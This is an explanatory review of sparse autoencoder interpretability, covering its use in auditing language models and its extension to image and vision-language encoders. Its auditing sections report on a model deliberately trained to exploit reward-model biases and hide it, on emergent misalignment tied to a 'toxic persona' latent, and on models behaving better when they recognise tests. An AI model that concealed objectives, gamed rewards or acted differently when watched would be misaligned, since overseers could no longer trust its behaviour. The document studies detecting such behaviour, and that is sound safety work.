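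In the discussion of DeepMind's results, one contributor compared SAEs to clustering algorithms. Different settings produce different clusters, none of them the true one, but the clusters can still help someone make sense of the data. Marks agreed and said he had always treated SAEs this way. He added that people who had hoped to use a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts to declare it safe probably did have to change their minds. This more modest view supports using SAEs to find hypotheses to test, but not concluding that a model lacks a dangerous concept because no latent represents it.

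### The error that remains

A complete inventory would also have to account for the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Gao's group had already found signs that widening the dictionary could not reduce this error below a certain level, and suggested that the remainder might be noise. If the error consisted only of concepts too rare to have their own latents, wider dictionaries would steadily remove it.

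Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, calls the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct "dark matter" and finds that it has structure. The tokens that SAEs reconstruct badly are largely the same whatever the dictionary's size or sparsity, and a significant fraction of the error is linearly predictable. Both findings fit the idea that SAEs systematically miss certain regions of the activation space. Engels suggests that these regions contain features that are active on most tokens. A sparse code represents such features poorly because each would take up some of the limited number of active latents on almost every token.

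To reduce the damage, he also tried freezing the SAE and fine-tuning the surrounding language model so that its predictions, computed from the reconstructions, came closer to the original model's. This removed 30 to 55 per cent of the extra prediction loss that the SAE had caused. But fine-tuning also changes the model that the researcher set out to explain. The fine-tuned model may have learned to do without the information missing from the reconstructions. In that case, the latents would explain the fine-tuned model's behaviour more completely, but not how the original model used that information.

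## Use inside the laboratories: auditing and explaining production models, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI used SAEs to find out what training had changed inside a production model and which of those changes affected its behaviour. This work was more open-ended than the tests that led Google DeepMind to give SAE research a lower priority, in which researchers knew what they were looking for.

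### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise tested whether researchers could uncover an objective that someone had deliberately trained into a model. Sam Marks and others built the model, and teams then tried to work out what it was pursuing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reused the model and described its construction. The researchers trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages:

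1. They pretrained it on text that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study supposedly found 52 preferences common to all reward models, the networks that score a model's responses during training. One was a liking for chocolate in recipes, and another was an aversion to telling users to see a doctor.
2. They used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

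The hidden objective was to exploit supposed errors in reward models. An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found a symptom but still has to connect it to that objective.

Bricken and other Anthropic researchers later gave the same task to an auditing agent, a language model that can question the target model and use tools such as an SAE. The agent could succeed only when the SAE's training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that an SAE trained on incriminating documents may work as a complicated search engine for finding them, because researchers label each latent from the passages that activate it. If so, the agent's success would show that the evidence was in the SAE's training data, but it would show much less about whether an SAE can reveal a model's objective from its activations.

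The failure also fits the frequency rule that Templeton's group found, since a fictitious study that never appears in the SAE's training text is unlikely to get its own latent.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

OpenAI's main case was emergent misalignment, whose cause was unknown. Betley and colleagues had coined the term after finding that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

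To find the cause, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text.
2. They ran both versions of the model on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour, and measured how much each latent's average activation had changed.
3. They took the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each.
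4. They kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at most 10 per cent of responses incoherent.

Both versions of the model shared one dictionary. The comparison required this because separately trained dictionaries can differ even for the same model.

The strongest of the ten latents, which Wang's group called the "toxic persona" latent, activates on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It responds especially to jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this latent made the model misbehave, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm.

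The researchers proposed that GPT-4o learns many kinds of character during pretraining. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because this makes the training examples easier to predict. Those characters would also do other bad things, so the model starts to misbehave in other ways too. Some independent evidence came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

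The toxic persona latent's activation increased more in every misaligned model in the study than in any aligned one. The researchers had picked the latent partly because it increased in misaligned models, which makes this result less impressive. A test on mixtures of good and bad training data is more persuasive. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the ordinary behavioural test found no misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

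Even so, no single latent reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. Steering with the toxic persona latent, for example, produced more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that their audit was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could spot it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

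They partly addressed the first problem by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, few enough for someone to read. But identifying which of the 100 cause harm still required a test for the harm.

The researchers reported that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods of finding directions. This is a useful first-hand account of research practice, but it isn't a controlled comparison like AxBench's. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples, which didn't depend on the SAE, largely removed the misbehaviour, even when the examples came from a different subject.

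*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts the comparison to cancel out changes caused only by the subject of the fine-tuning data, which removes one source of false leads. It takes the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases in each subject area, then selects among them by hand, favouring those with labels about jailbreaks, deception, toxicity or refusal. Because the selection depends on the labels, it could miss a harmful latent with an innocent-sounding label.

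### Latents that respond to tests

In September 2025, Anthropic applied a similar comparison to a model it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the model's safety tests, presents this as the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release that the company knows of. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken partway through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They then compared an early snapshot with the final model.

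Several of the latents whose activation had increased most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct respond to fake or fictional content. One fires on false statements and promotes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious". Another fires on machine-generated filler text, and a third on discussions of AI safety. The model also remarked more often that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic therefore asked whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, including when it didn't say so.

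The researchers steered the model away from ten SAE latents and four contrastive vectors, one at a time. They made each contrastive vector by subtracting the activation for a prompt such as "The following is a real scenario" from the activation for the same sentence with "fictional" in place of "real".

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Highest misconduct when steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
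|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

On the synthetic temptations, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some directions led to misconduct. Ten random latents, applied at the same strength as the chosen ones, reduced these mentions less and produced no misconduct, so the strength of the steering alone probably doesn't explain the results.

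Another possible explanation is that a direction representing "this is a test" might also contain part of what makes the model behave ethically, so that removing one removes both. Anthropic thought the labels made this less likely but could not rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, with the "fake or suspicious content" latent suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while noting that this broke the rules. A failure to notice the problem therefore cannot explain that case, but a weaker inclination to act on the rule could.

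The researchers also examined 1,000 responses that the earlier snapshot produced without steering. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. Recognising tests therefore seems to account for a small part of the variation in ordinary behaviour.

The analysis led Anthropic to conclude that some of the model's apparent improvement over earlier models came from recognising tests, and that the company needed more realistic tests. Anthropic still judged the model at least as well aligned as its predecessors, because steering the final model never raised its misconduct above theirs.

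The SAE was most useful at the start, when it drew attention to a change in the model's internals. Even then, someone had to recognise which latents mattered, because the lists of those that had increased most also included latents for colons after JSON field names and for fragments of words. The simpler contrastive vectors also worked for the steering experiments.

### SAEs in the 2026 system cards

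For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated the steering experiment with contrastive vectors alone. Suppressing them modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic noted that checking whether a situation is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also check in real use. Zvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be hard to test. He also pointed out that steering made the model talk less about being tested but had little effect on its unspoken recognition of tests. If so, the experiment can't show how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

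In the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers used SAE latents differently, to help explain how the model reached an answer, which a simple deception detector could not have done. In one test, they gave the model an arithmetic problem and a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like deception. An attribution graph built from SAE latents showed that the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that its reply drew more strongly on that answer than on the tool's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

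Anthropic also trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's card. The SAE's latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, describes an automated system that monitored the model's training. It periodically sampled transcripts and used latents related to deception, distress, awareness of tests and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

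SAEs suit monitoring because calculating their latents takes little compute, so it can be done for very large amounts of text. But given Templeton's warning about deception latents, an alert is only a reason to read the transcript and look for other evidence.

Later cards also include conclusions drawn from the models' internals. In *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though this distinction has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. The summaries of these cards refer only to interpretability or internal representations in general, so they are not evidence for SAEs.

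### Natural language autoencoders

By May 2026, Anthropic had a tool that needs no fixed list of latents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation into a short text and then reconstructs the activation from that text. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place of a word's vector and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, and has to recover the activation from the explanation alone. For an activation x and an explanation z, the loss is

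L = ‖x − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that make this error small. The text does the job that sparse latents do in an SAE.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave an explained variance of 30 to 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 60 and 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the explanations did not seem to carry information between the two parts in a private code.

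NLAs helped solve a problem with early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. An SAE might have had a latent for Russian too, but the NLA gave the researchers a readable hypothesis without their having to find and label a latent first.

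The explanations also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Researchers can check claims about the input by reading it, but reading the input does not show whether the model suspects a test.

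To get around this, Fraser-Taliente's group changed how likely the model was to suspect a test. Signs of suspicion in the explanations generally became more frequent when the group steered the model towards test awareness, and less frequent when it made the prompts more realistic. In ordinary runs of 10 of the 16 evaluations, explanations from more than 5 per cent of transcripts mentioned a test. In seven of those ten, the model itself never mentioned one. The group advised using these rates only for comparison, because it counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled tokens showed suspicion.

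### The auditing test, repeated with both tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the hidden objective. They trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer, both on general text without the invented Oxford documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different combinations of tools. The agent succeeded only if it established that the model knew the reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon.

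Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded even without access to the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any setting. It had latents for individual symptoms, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented reward-model bias. Noqta (2026) reports success rates of 12 to 15 per cent with an NLA and under 3 per cent with the alternatives.

The comparison also gave the NLA an advantage beyond its written output. It began as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the Oxford documents, while the SAE learned its latents from text without them. A laboratory can legitimately use this advantage when auditing its own model, but the result doesn't show that text is always a better form of explanation than a list of latents. The layer also mattered, since reward models did not appear in the output of an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model. When agents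 could search the pretraining data alone, they usually found the Oxford documents quickly, and the NLA gave no benefit.

An NLA can express relations between concepts and describe concepts for which an SAE's dictionary has no latent. It may also pick up information that is not stored as directions. But its explanations are much harder to check, because the verbaliser is a full language model that might add its own inferences, whereas an SAE's reading comes from a simple operation on the activation. An NLA also needs a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and explaining every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. An SAE is therefore still the more realistic choice for monitoring a whole training run.

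### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, which introduces another way to turn activations into words, called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here measure how a small change in an activation would change the model's outputs. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens averages these effects over many contexts to find the concepts that an activation is "poised to verbalize".

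An older tool, the logit lens, converts a middle-layer activation directly into scores for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. The Jacobian lens accounts for what those layers usually do with the activation, and it covers later outputs as well as the next token. In the Dallas question used earlier for attribution graphs, the next word is "Austin", but a middle-layer activation might also make "Texas" more likely in later text. The Jacobian lens could then reveal "Texas" as an intermediate step.

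Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such representations to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. The comparison is about how the model uses information. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, stresses that Anthropic's work does not show whether Claude has experiences.

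For an auditor, the lens has two advantages over a dictionary. Its readings are already words, so nobody has to label thousands of latents, and they reflect an effect on the model's output, which researchers have to test separately for a latent. But because the lens averages across contexts, it may barely register a direction that promotes a word in one context and suppresses it in another. It also misses processing that the model isn't poised to put into words, including the kind of latent that Liu and Deng found, which influences attention without promoting any clear group of tokens. Fraser-Taliente's group raised a related concern about NLAs, that a model with a hidden backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger. A dictionary could still have a latent for that trigger if it appeared often enough in the SAE's training text.

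## Image encoders and the first evidence across modalities, 2021 to 2026

The idea that one unit can respond to several forms of the same concept predates sparse autoencoders for language models. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported neurons in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, that respond to photographs of a person, drawings of them and their written name. These neurons are in the half of CLIP that processes images, so they received the name as a picture of letters. The finding showed that an image network can connect a face with a written name, but not that it represents the person in the same way as a network that reads text.

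In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported a result that raised hopes for a method that works on both images and text. They had trained their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on text alone, yet some latents also fired on images of the same concepts. The dictionaries could not have learned this from their training data, so if the Golden Gate latent fires on a photograph of the bridge, Claude must use similar directions for the photograph and the words.

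The group illustrated this by showing example images beside example texts for the Golden Gate latent and the three others it had picked as easy to interpret. Claude 3 Opus had graded only these latents' activations on text, so its grades don't cover images.

Four selected examples are not enough to estimate how common such latents are. If only one latent in a thousand fired on matching images, a dictionary with a million live latents would still contain a thousand good examples to select from. Even if the four had been drawn at random, all four would fire on matching images one time in sixteen in a dictionary where only half the latents do. To measure the rate, researchers would have to draw latents at random, collect images that do and don't match each label, and count how often each latent fires.

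### How CLIP works

CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. During training, CLIP compares each image vector u_i with every caption vector v_j in a large batch. The loss for image i is

L_i = −ln [ exp(s · cos(u_i, v_i)) / Σ_j exp(s · cos(u_i, v_j)) ]

where s is a learned scale. The loss is low when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. To classify a photograph with the trained model, a user encodes the names of the possible classes and picks the one closest to the image.

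The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into a grid of patches and processes them like text tokens. An extra class token collects information about the whole image. Researchers can train an SAE on whole-image vectors, which gives one example per picture and latents that describe the picture as a whole. They can also train it on patch vectors, which gives hundreds of examples per picture and lets them locate a concept by mapping the patches where its latent fires.

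*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used an SAE called PatchSAE to study what changes when developers adapt CLIP to a new task by learning a prompt for it. The latents' activations changed slightly, and concepts already present in the original model could explain most of the improvement in classification.

### What changes from text to images

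Image datasets provide fewer distinct training examples than text. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.28 million training images, while even Bloom's small dictionaries for GPT-2 used 300 million tokens each. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) trained most of their SAEs on ImageNet's whole-image vectors for 100,000 steps of 4,096 vectors each. This required about 410 million vectors, so each image was used about 320 times.

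Counting patches instead of pictures makes a dataset look larger. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) cut each ImageNet picture into 196 patches for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. This produced over 250 million patch vectors, or about 12.5 billion over 50 passes, which is within the range that Gemma Scope used for text. But they all came from the same 1.28 million pictures, and neighbouring patches are often almost identical, as when a clear sky fills dozens of them.

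An ordinary SAE also ignores how an image's patches are arranged. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, show a park-bench latent that also fires on grass. On a measure of how consistently a latent tracks one concept, their latents at one layer of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL averaged 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text.

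### Naming latents from pictures

Image latents are also harder to label. A latent that fires on five photographs of red buses might stand for buses, the colour red, city streets or large painted surfaces. Researchers commonly black out the patches where the latent is inactive and ask a vision-language model what the remaining patches have in common.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, tested how well such labels fit latents from the language half of a vision-language model. They used CLIP to compare the images behind each label with all the labels, and counted a success if the right label ranked near the top. Averaged over cut-offs from first place to the top five, the older procedure succeeded 25 per cent of the time, and a new procedure that also gave the labelling model a question and answer about each image succeeded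 66 per cent of the time. However, the new procedure produced labels from images for only about 600 of the 5,000 latents, compared with 1,391 for the older one, so part of the improvement may come from leaving the harder latents unlabelled.

Researchers can use CLIP to name latents without a labelling model. An SAE trained on CLIP's whole-image vectors learns directions in the space that CLIP also uses for text, so researchers can encode a large vocabulary with the text encoder and give each latent the word whose vector is closest to its direction. In 2024, Rao and colleagues discovered concepts and then named them this way to build image classifiers that rely on the named concepts. A latent can only get a fitting name if the vocabulary contains one, and it may not fire on images of the thing named even when the word's vector is close to its direction.

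### The monosemanticity score

Pach's group wanted a measure of whether a latent tracks one visual concept that doesn't require a label. It works as follows.

1. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns each test image into a vector. The similarity s_nm of images n and m is the cosine similarity of their vectors.
2. The latent's activations on all the images are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving a_n for image n.
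3. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of different images, weighted by the product of their activations:

MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That version would give very low scores to any latent that rarely fires, so it cannot have produced the high scores reported.)

Suppose a latent fires at 1 on two photographs of parrots with a similarity of 0.8, and at 0.5 on a car that has a similarity of 0 to both. The three pairs of images have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is 0.8/2, or 0.4. If the activation on the car drops to 0.1, the score rises to 0.67.

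To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people the 16 images that activated each of two units most strongly and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three answers agreed with the score in 79 per cent of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was close to chance when the two scores were almost equal and above 90 per cent when they were far apart.

The best neuron scored 0.01 at every layer tested in a large CLIP model. The best latent scored at least 0.57 in a dictionary as wide as the layer, and 1.00 in dictionaries 64 times as wide. But a latent that fires on two nearly identical photographs can also score 1.00, and a wider dictionary is more likely to contain one, so the averages are more informative. For nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries at CLIP's final output, the average was 0.16 at the original width, peaked at 0.23 with four times as many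 latents, and fell to 0.13 with 64 times as many.

The comparison with neurons is also not entirely fair, because the score rewards sparsity as well as having a single meaning. A CLIP neuron has some value for every image, so after rescaling, nearly every image gets a substantial weight. The neuron's score then approaches the average similarity of two random images, even if its strongest images have something in common. This explains why the neurons' scores hardly differ from one another.

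Sparser dictionaries did score higher, at a considerable cost in accuracy:

| Active latents per image | Average score | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

### Steering through the image encoder

LLaVA is an open vision-language model that passes CLIP's patch vectors through a projector into a language model. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE after the CLIP encoder, fixed one latent at a chosen value on every patch, and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged language model. Given a blank white image and a request for a short love poem, LLaVA wrote more and more about pencils as the researchers raised the value of a pencil latent. When they set a knife latent to negative values, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but still described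 the strawberries next to them.

In a larger test, they steered with 1,000 latents in turn and asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word. They used CLIP to measure how similar each answer was to the 16 images that most strongly activated the latent. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, photographs averaged 0.185 with a random class name and 0.283 with the correct one, so the steered answers were about three-quarters of the way from random to correct. The average doesn't show how many latents worked, and the test didn't include a comparison with a simpler steering direction such as a difference in means.

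In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that only 10 to 15 per cent of latents in CLIP's deeper layers were steerable, but they reported ten times better coverage of concepts than with neurons. They also used steerable latents to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which someone puts a misleading word in a picture to make the model misclassify it. The defence makes practical use of the connection between objects and written words seen in the 2021 neurons.

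### Dictionaries that change between runs

Training an SAE twice on the same image encoder can produce two different dictionaries, as it can with language models. Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing the latents of two dictionaries so that their average cosine similarity was as high as possible. For TopK dictionaries trained on DINOv2 that differed only in their random seed, the average was 0.54.

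Their archetypal SAE restricts where the directions can point. The researchers first grouped the training activations into 32,000 clusters, with centres c_j. Each latent's direction must then be close to a weighted average of these centres:

d_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j + a small correction

The weights w_ij cannot be negative and must add up to 1, which keeps each direction near the data. An ordinary SAE can place a direction far from any real activation. Similarity between runs rose to 0.93, while explained variance fell only from 89.5 to 89.3 per cent.

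Some of this stability may come from how the directions are initialized. In the published code outline, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres instead of a random point, so runs that share the centres begin with the same dictionary. Getting the same dictionary from different runs also doesn't show that it is correct.

A test with known answers gives better evidence. Fel's group made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20 and checked whether some latent fired exactly when a given object was present. On DINOv2, the TopK SAE reached 81 per cent accuracy and the archetypal SAE 94 per cent. The TopK result is poor, because a latent that never fires would be right 80 per cent of the time with sets of 20 objects and 56 per cent with sets of 9.

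The instability is also concentrated in latents that contribute little. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five dictionaries of 4,096 latents on SigLIP 2, a model of the same kind as CLIP. The average similarity between them was 0.16. But 512 latents accounted for about 99 per cent of the total activation, and the similarity rose to 0.92 when the researchers compared only the 512 most used latents from each run. Some of the unstable latents still stood for clear concepts, such as yaks or Valentine's hearts, so a researcher who finds a rare concept in one dictionary may not find it in another.

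### Why image and text latents stay apart

CLIP's training brings matching images and captions closer together than mismatched ones, but image and caption vectors still occupy separate regions of the shared space. Liang and colleagues described this modality gap in 2022. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that two images, or two captions, are on average more similar to each other than an image is to a caption.

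The CLIP loss gives the model little reason to close the gap. Suppose every image vector contains a component of size g along some direction m, and every caption vector contains −g along it. Let a and b be unit vectors for the content of an image and a caption, both at right angles to m. Then

u = √(1 − g²) a + g m

v = √(1 − g²) b − g m

cos(u, v) = (1 − g²)(a · b) − g²

The final term, −g², is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the loss. The factor (1 − g²) shrinks all the differences equally, and a larger scale s can undo that. The model can therefore rank captions just as well with a gap as without one.

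When a dictionary is trained on both image and text vectors, an L1 penalty favors separate latents for each. Suppose a photograph of a dog is p + m and its caption is p − m, where p and m are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the photograph and caption share a dog latent, each also needs a second latent for its modality, for an L1 penalty of 2. If they have separate dog latents, each needs only one latent, and the penalty is 1.41. A "snake" latent absorbs "starts with S" for the same reason, and here every instance of a concept comes with one modality or the other.

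Papadimitriou's group found the pattern this would predict. It trained dictionaries on 600,000 image and caption vectors from each of four models, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. For each latent, it calculated the share of average activation that came from images:

modality score = mean on images / (mean on images + mean on text)

In all four models, scores clustered near 0 and 1. Latents that fired almost exclusively on one modality accounted for nearly all the activation. Switching the training mix from five images per caption to five captions per image changed how many latents of each kind appeared, but the most heavily used latents stayed much the same.

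Many of these latents nevertheless have directions that barely distinguish images from text. When the researchers used each direction as a classifier for modality, the most active latents were often very accurate, but a substantial number were close to chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. The researchers explain that the SAE's threshold turns a small difference into an all-or-nothing one. For example, a latent's encoder might give content a weight of 0.95 and modality a weight of 0.3. If a photograph and its caption both score 0.5 on content, but the photograph scores 0.6 on modality and the caption −0.6, the latent's values before the threshold are 0.66 for the photograph and 0.30 for the caption. With a threshold of 0.5, the latent fires only on the photograph, although its direction mostly represents content.

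### Pairs of latents that bridge the gap

If image and text latents are mostly separate, the connection between a photograph and its caption must come from pairs of latents. Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score for image latent i and text latent j:

B_ij = average of (f_i on the image × f_j on its caption) × cos(d_i, d_j)

The average is over matching pairs. The score is high when the two latents fire on the same pairs and have similar directions. For example, a latent for pictures of surfboards had high scores with a group of latents for related descriptions.

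The definition of the bridge score follows from how CLIP compares vectors. If the image and caption reconstructions are both sums of latent values times directions of length 1, their dot product is the sum of f_i f_j cos(d_i, d_j) over all pairs of latents. The bridge scores split the average similarity of matching images and captions into contributions from each pair of latents. But CLIP also has to give mismatched images and captions a lower similarity, and two latents that fire on almost everything could have a high bridge score without helping the model choose the right caption. Subtracting the same average for mismatched images and captions would separate these latents from ones that help with matching. Removing a bridged latent would test whether matching depends on it.

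These results show that a shared space isn't enough to produce shared latents. They are consistent with the results from Claude because the two setups differ. CLIP's encoders process images and text separately, and only their final outputs share a space, whereas Claude's text-trained dictionary was applied to a layer that processes both.

### Building sparsity into CLIP

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, argue that the separation comes from adding sparsity after training. They changed CLIP itself, widening its output vector from 768 numbers to 55,296 and applying ReLU so that no number can be negative. They trained the model on 2.2 billion image and caption pairs with the usual CLIP loss and no reconstruction term. After training, fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers were active for a typical input.

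The ReLU leaves no negative entries in the image and text vectors, so only entries active in both add to their similarity. If images and captions used separate entries, every similarity would be zero and CLIP could not match them. The model therefore has to use the same entries for both, whereas sharing entries does not lower an SAE's loss. On Papadimitriou's modality score, most of Sparse CLIP's entries responded to both images and text, and this was already true 1 per cent of the way through training.

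The researchers could name an entry by finding which of 98,619 words activated it most, and check the name against images. For instance, the top words and images for the "dog" entry matched across photographs, logos and written words. Some entries changed meaning during training, including one that went from goatees to Ryan Gosling to David Beckham.

Qin's group trained two sparse versions and compared them with an ordinary, dense CLIP of the same basic design (all figures except the first row are percentages correct):

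| | Dense | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entries active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Average of six general classification tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of six fine-grained tests | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The averages support the claim that sparsity need not reduce classification accuracy. But retrieval got worse, and more so in the sparser model. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly represent the main subject of a picture, while the captions in this test often mention several things. The wider output also adds 14 per cent to the image encoder's parameters, and the group could not tell whether the gains came from sparsity or the extra parameters.

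For comparison, they tested an SAE fitted to a smaller, already trained CLIP model. Using its reconstructions lowered the general average from 57.5 to 56.6 and ImageNet accuracy from 68.8 to 67.5. The 1.3-point loss on ImageNet is not much larger than Sparse CLIP's 0.9. The images that activated a given Sparse CLIP entry were also more similar to one another, with an average similarity of up to 0.56, compared with 0.52 for the SAE and 0.49 for the dataset as a whole.

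Qin and colleagues acknowledge that what they learn from a sparse model doesn't transfer directly to the dense CLIP models already in use. Bricken's group had also faced the choice between training sparse models and decomposing ordinary ones after training, and chose to decompose ordinary language models. Anyone who wants to explain the encoder inside an existing vision-language model still has to decompose it, unless the developers retrain the model with a sparse encoder. Qin's group trained a vision-language model on Sparse CLIP's output on a small scale. Changing one or two entries in that output could make the model describe a dog as a cat, but changing more of them at high strength often made its answers abnormally long.

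## Vision-language models that write text: what carries over and what does not

CLIP compares pictures with captions but cannot generate text. LLaVA and similar vision-language models answer questions about a picture by feeding it to a language model as extra tokens. Pictures and words then pass through the same layers, so at each layer, one dictionary could describe both.

### The pipeline and three places for an SAE

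A LLaVA-type model produces an answer in four steps:

1. The vision encoder, often CLIP's image half, turns each patch of the picture into a vector.
2. The projector, a network of one or two layers, converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses. The results are the image tokens.
3. The image tokens join the vectors for the user's words in one sequence.
4. The language model processes the sequence and writes the answer token by token.

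Image tokens can far outnumber text tokens. LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA, uses 576 tokens for its basic view of a picture, while a short question may take ten or twenty. InstructBLIP, by contrast, compresses each picture into 32 tokens. Chameleon converts pictures into discrete tokens that it handles the same way as words.

An SAE in the vision encoder shows what the encoder has detected, but not what the language model does with it. An SAE on the projector's output would show what the language model receives. The language model's residual stream carries both image and text tokens, so it is the natural place to look for SAE latents that respond to both. Researchers can train a new SAE there on images and text, or reuse one already trained and labelled on text alone.

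### A new dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT

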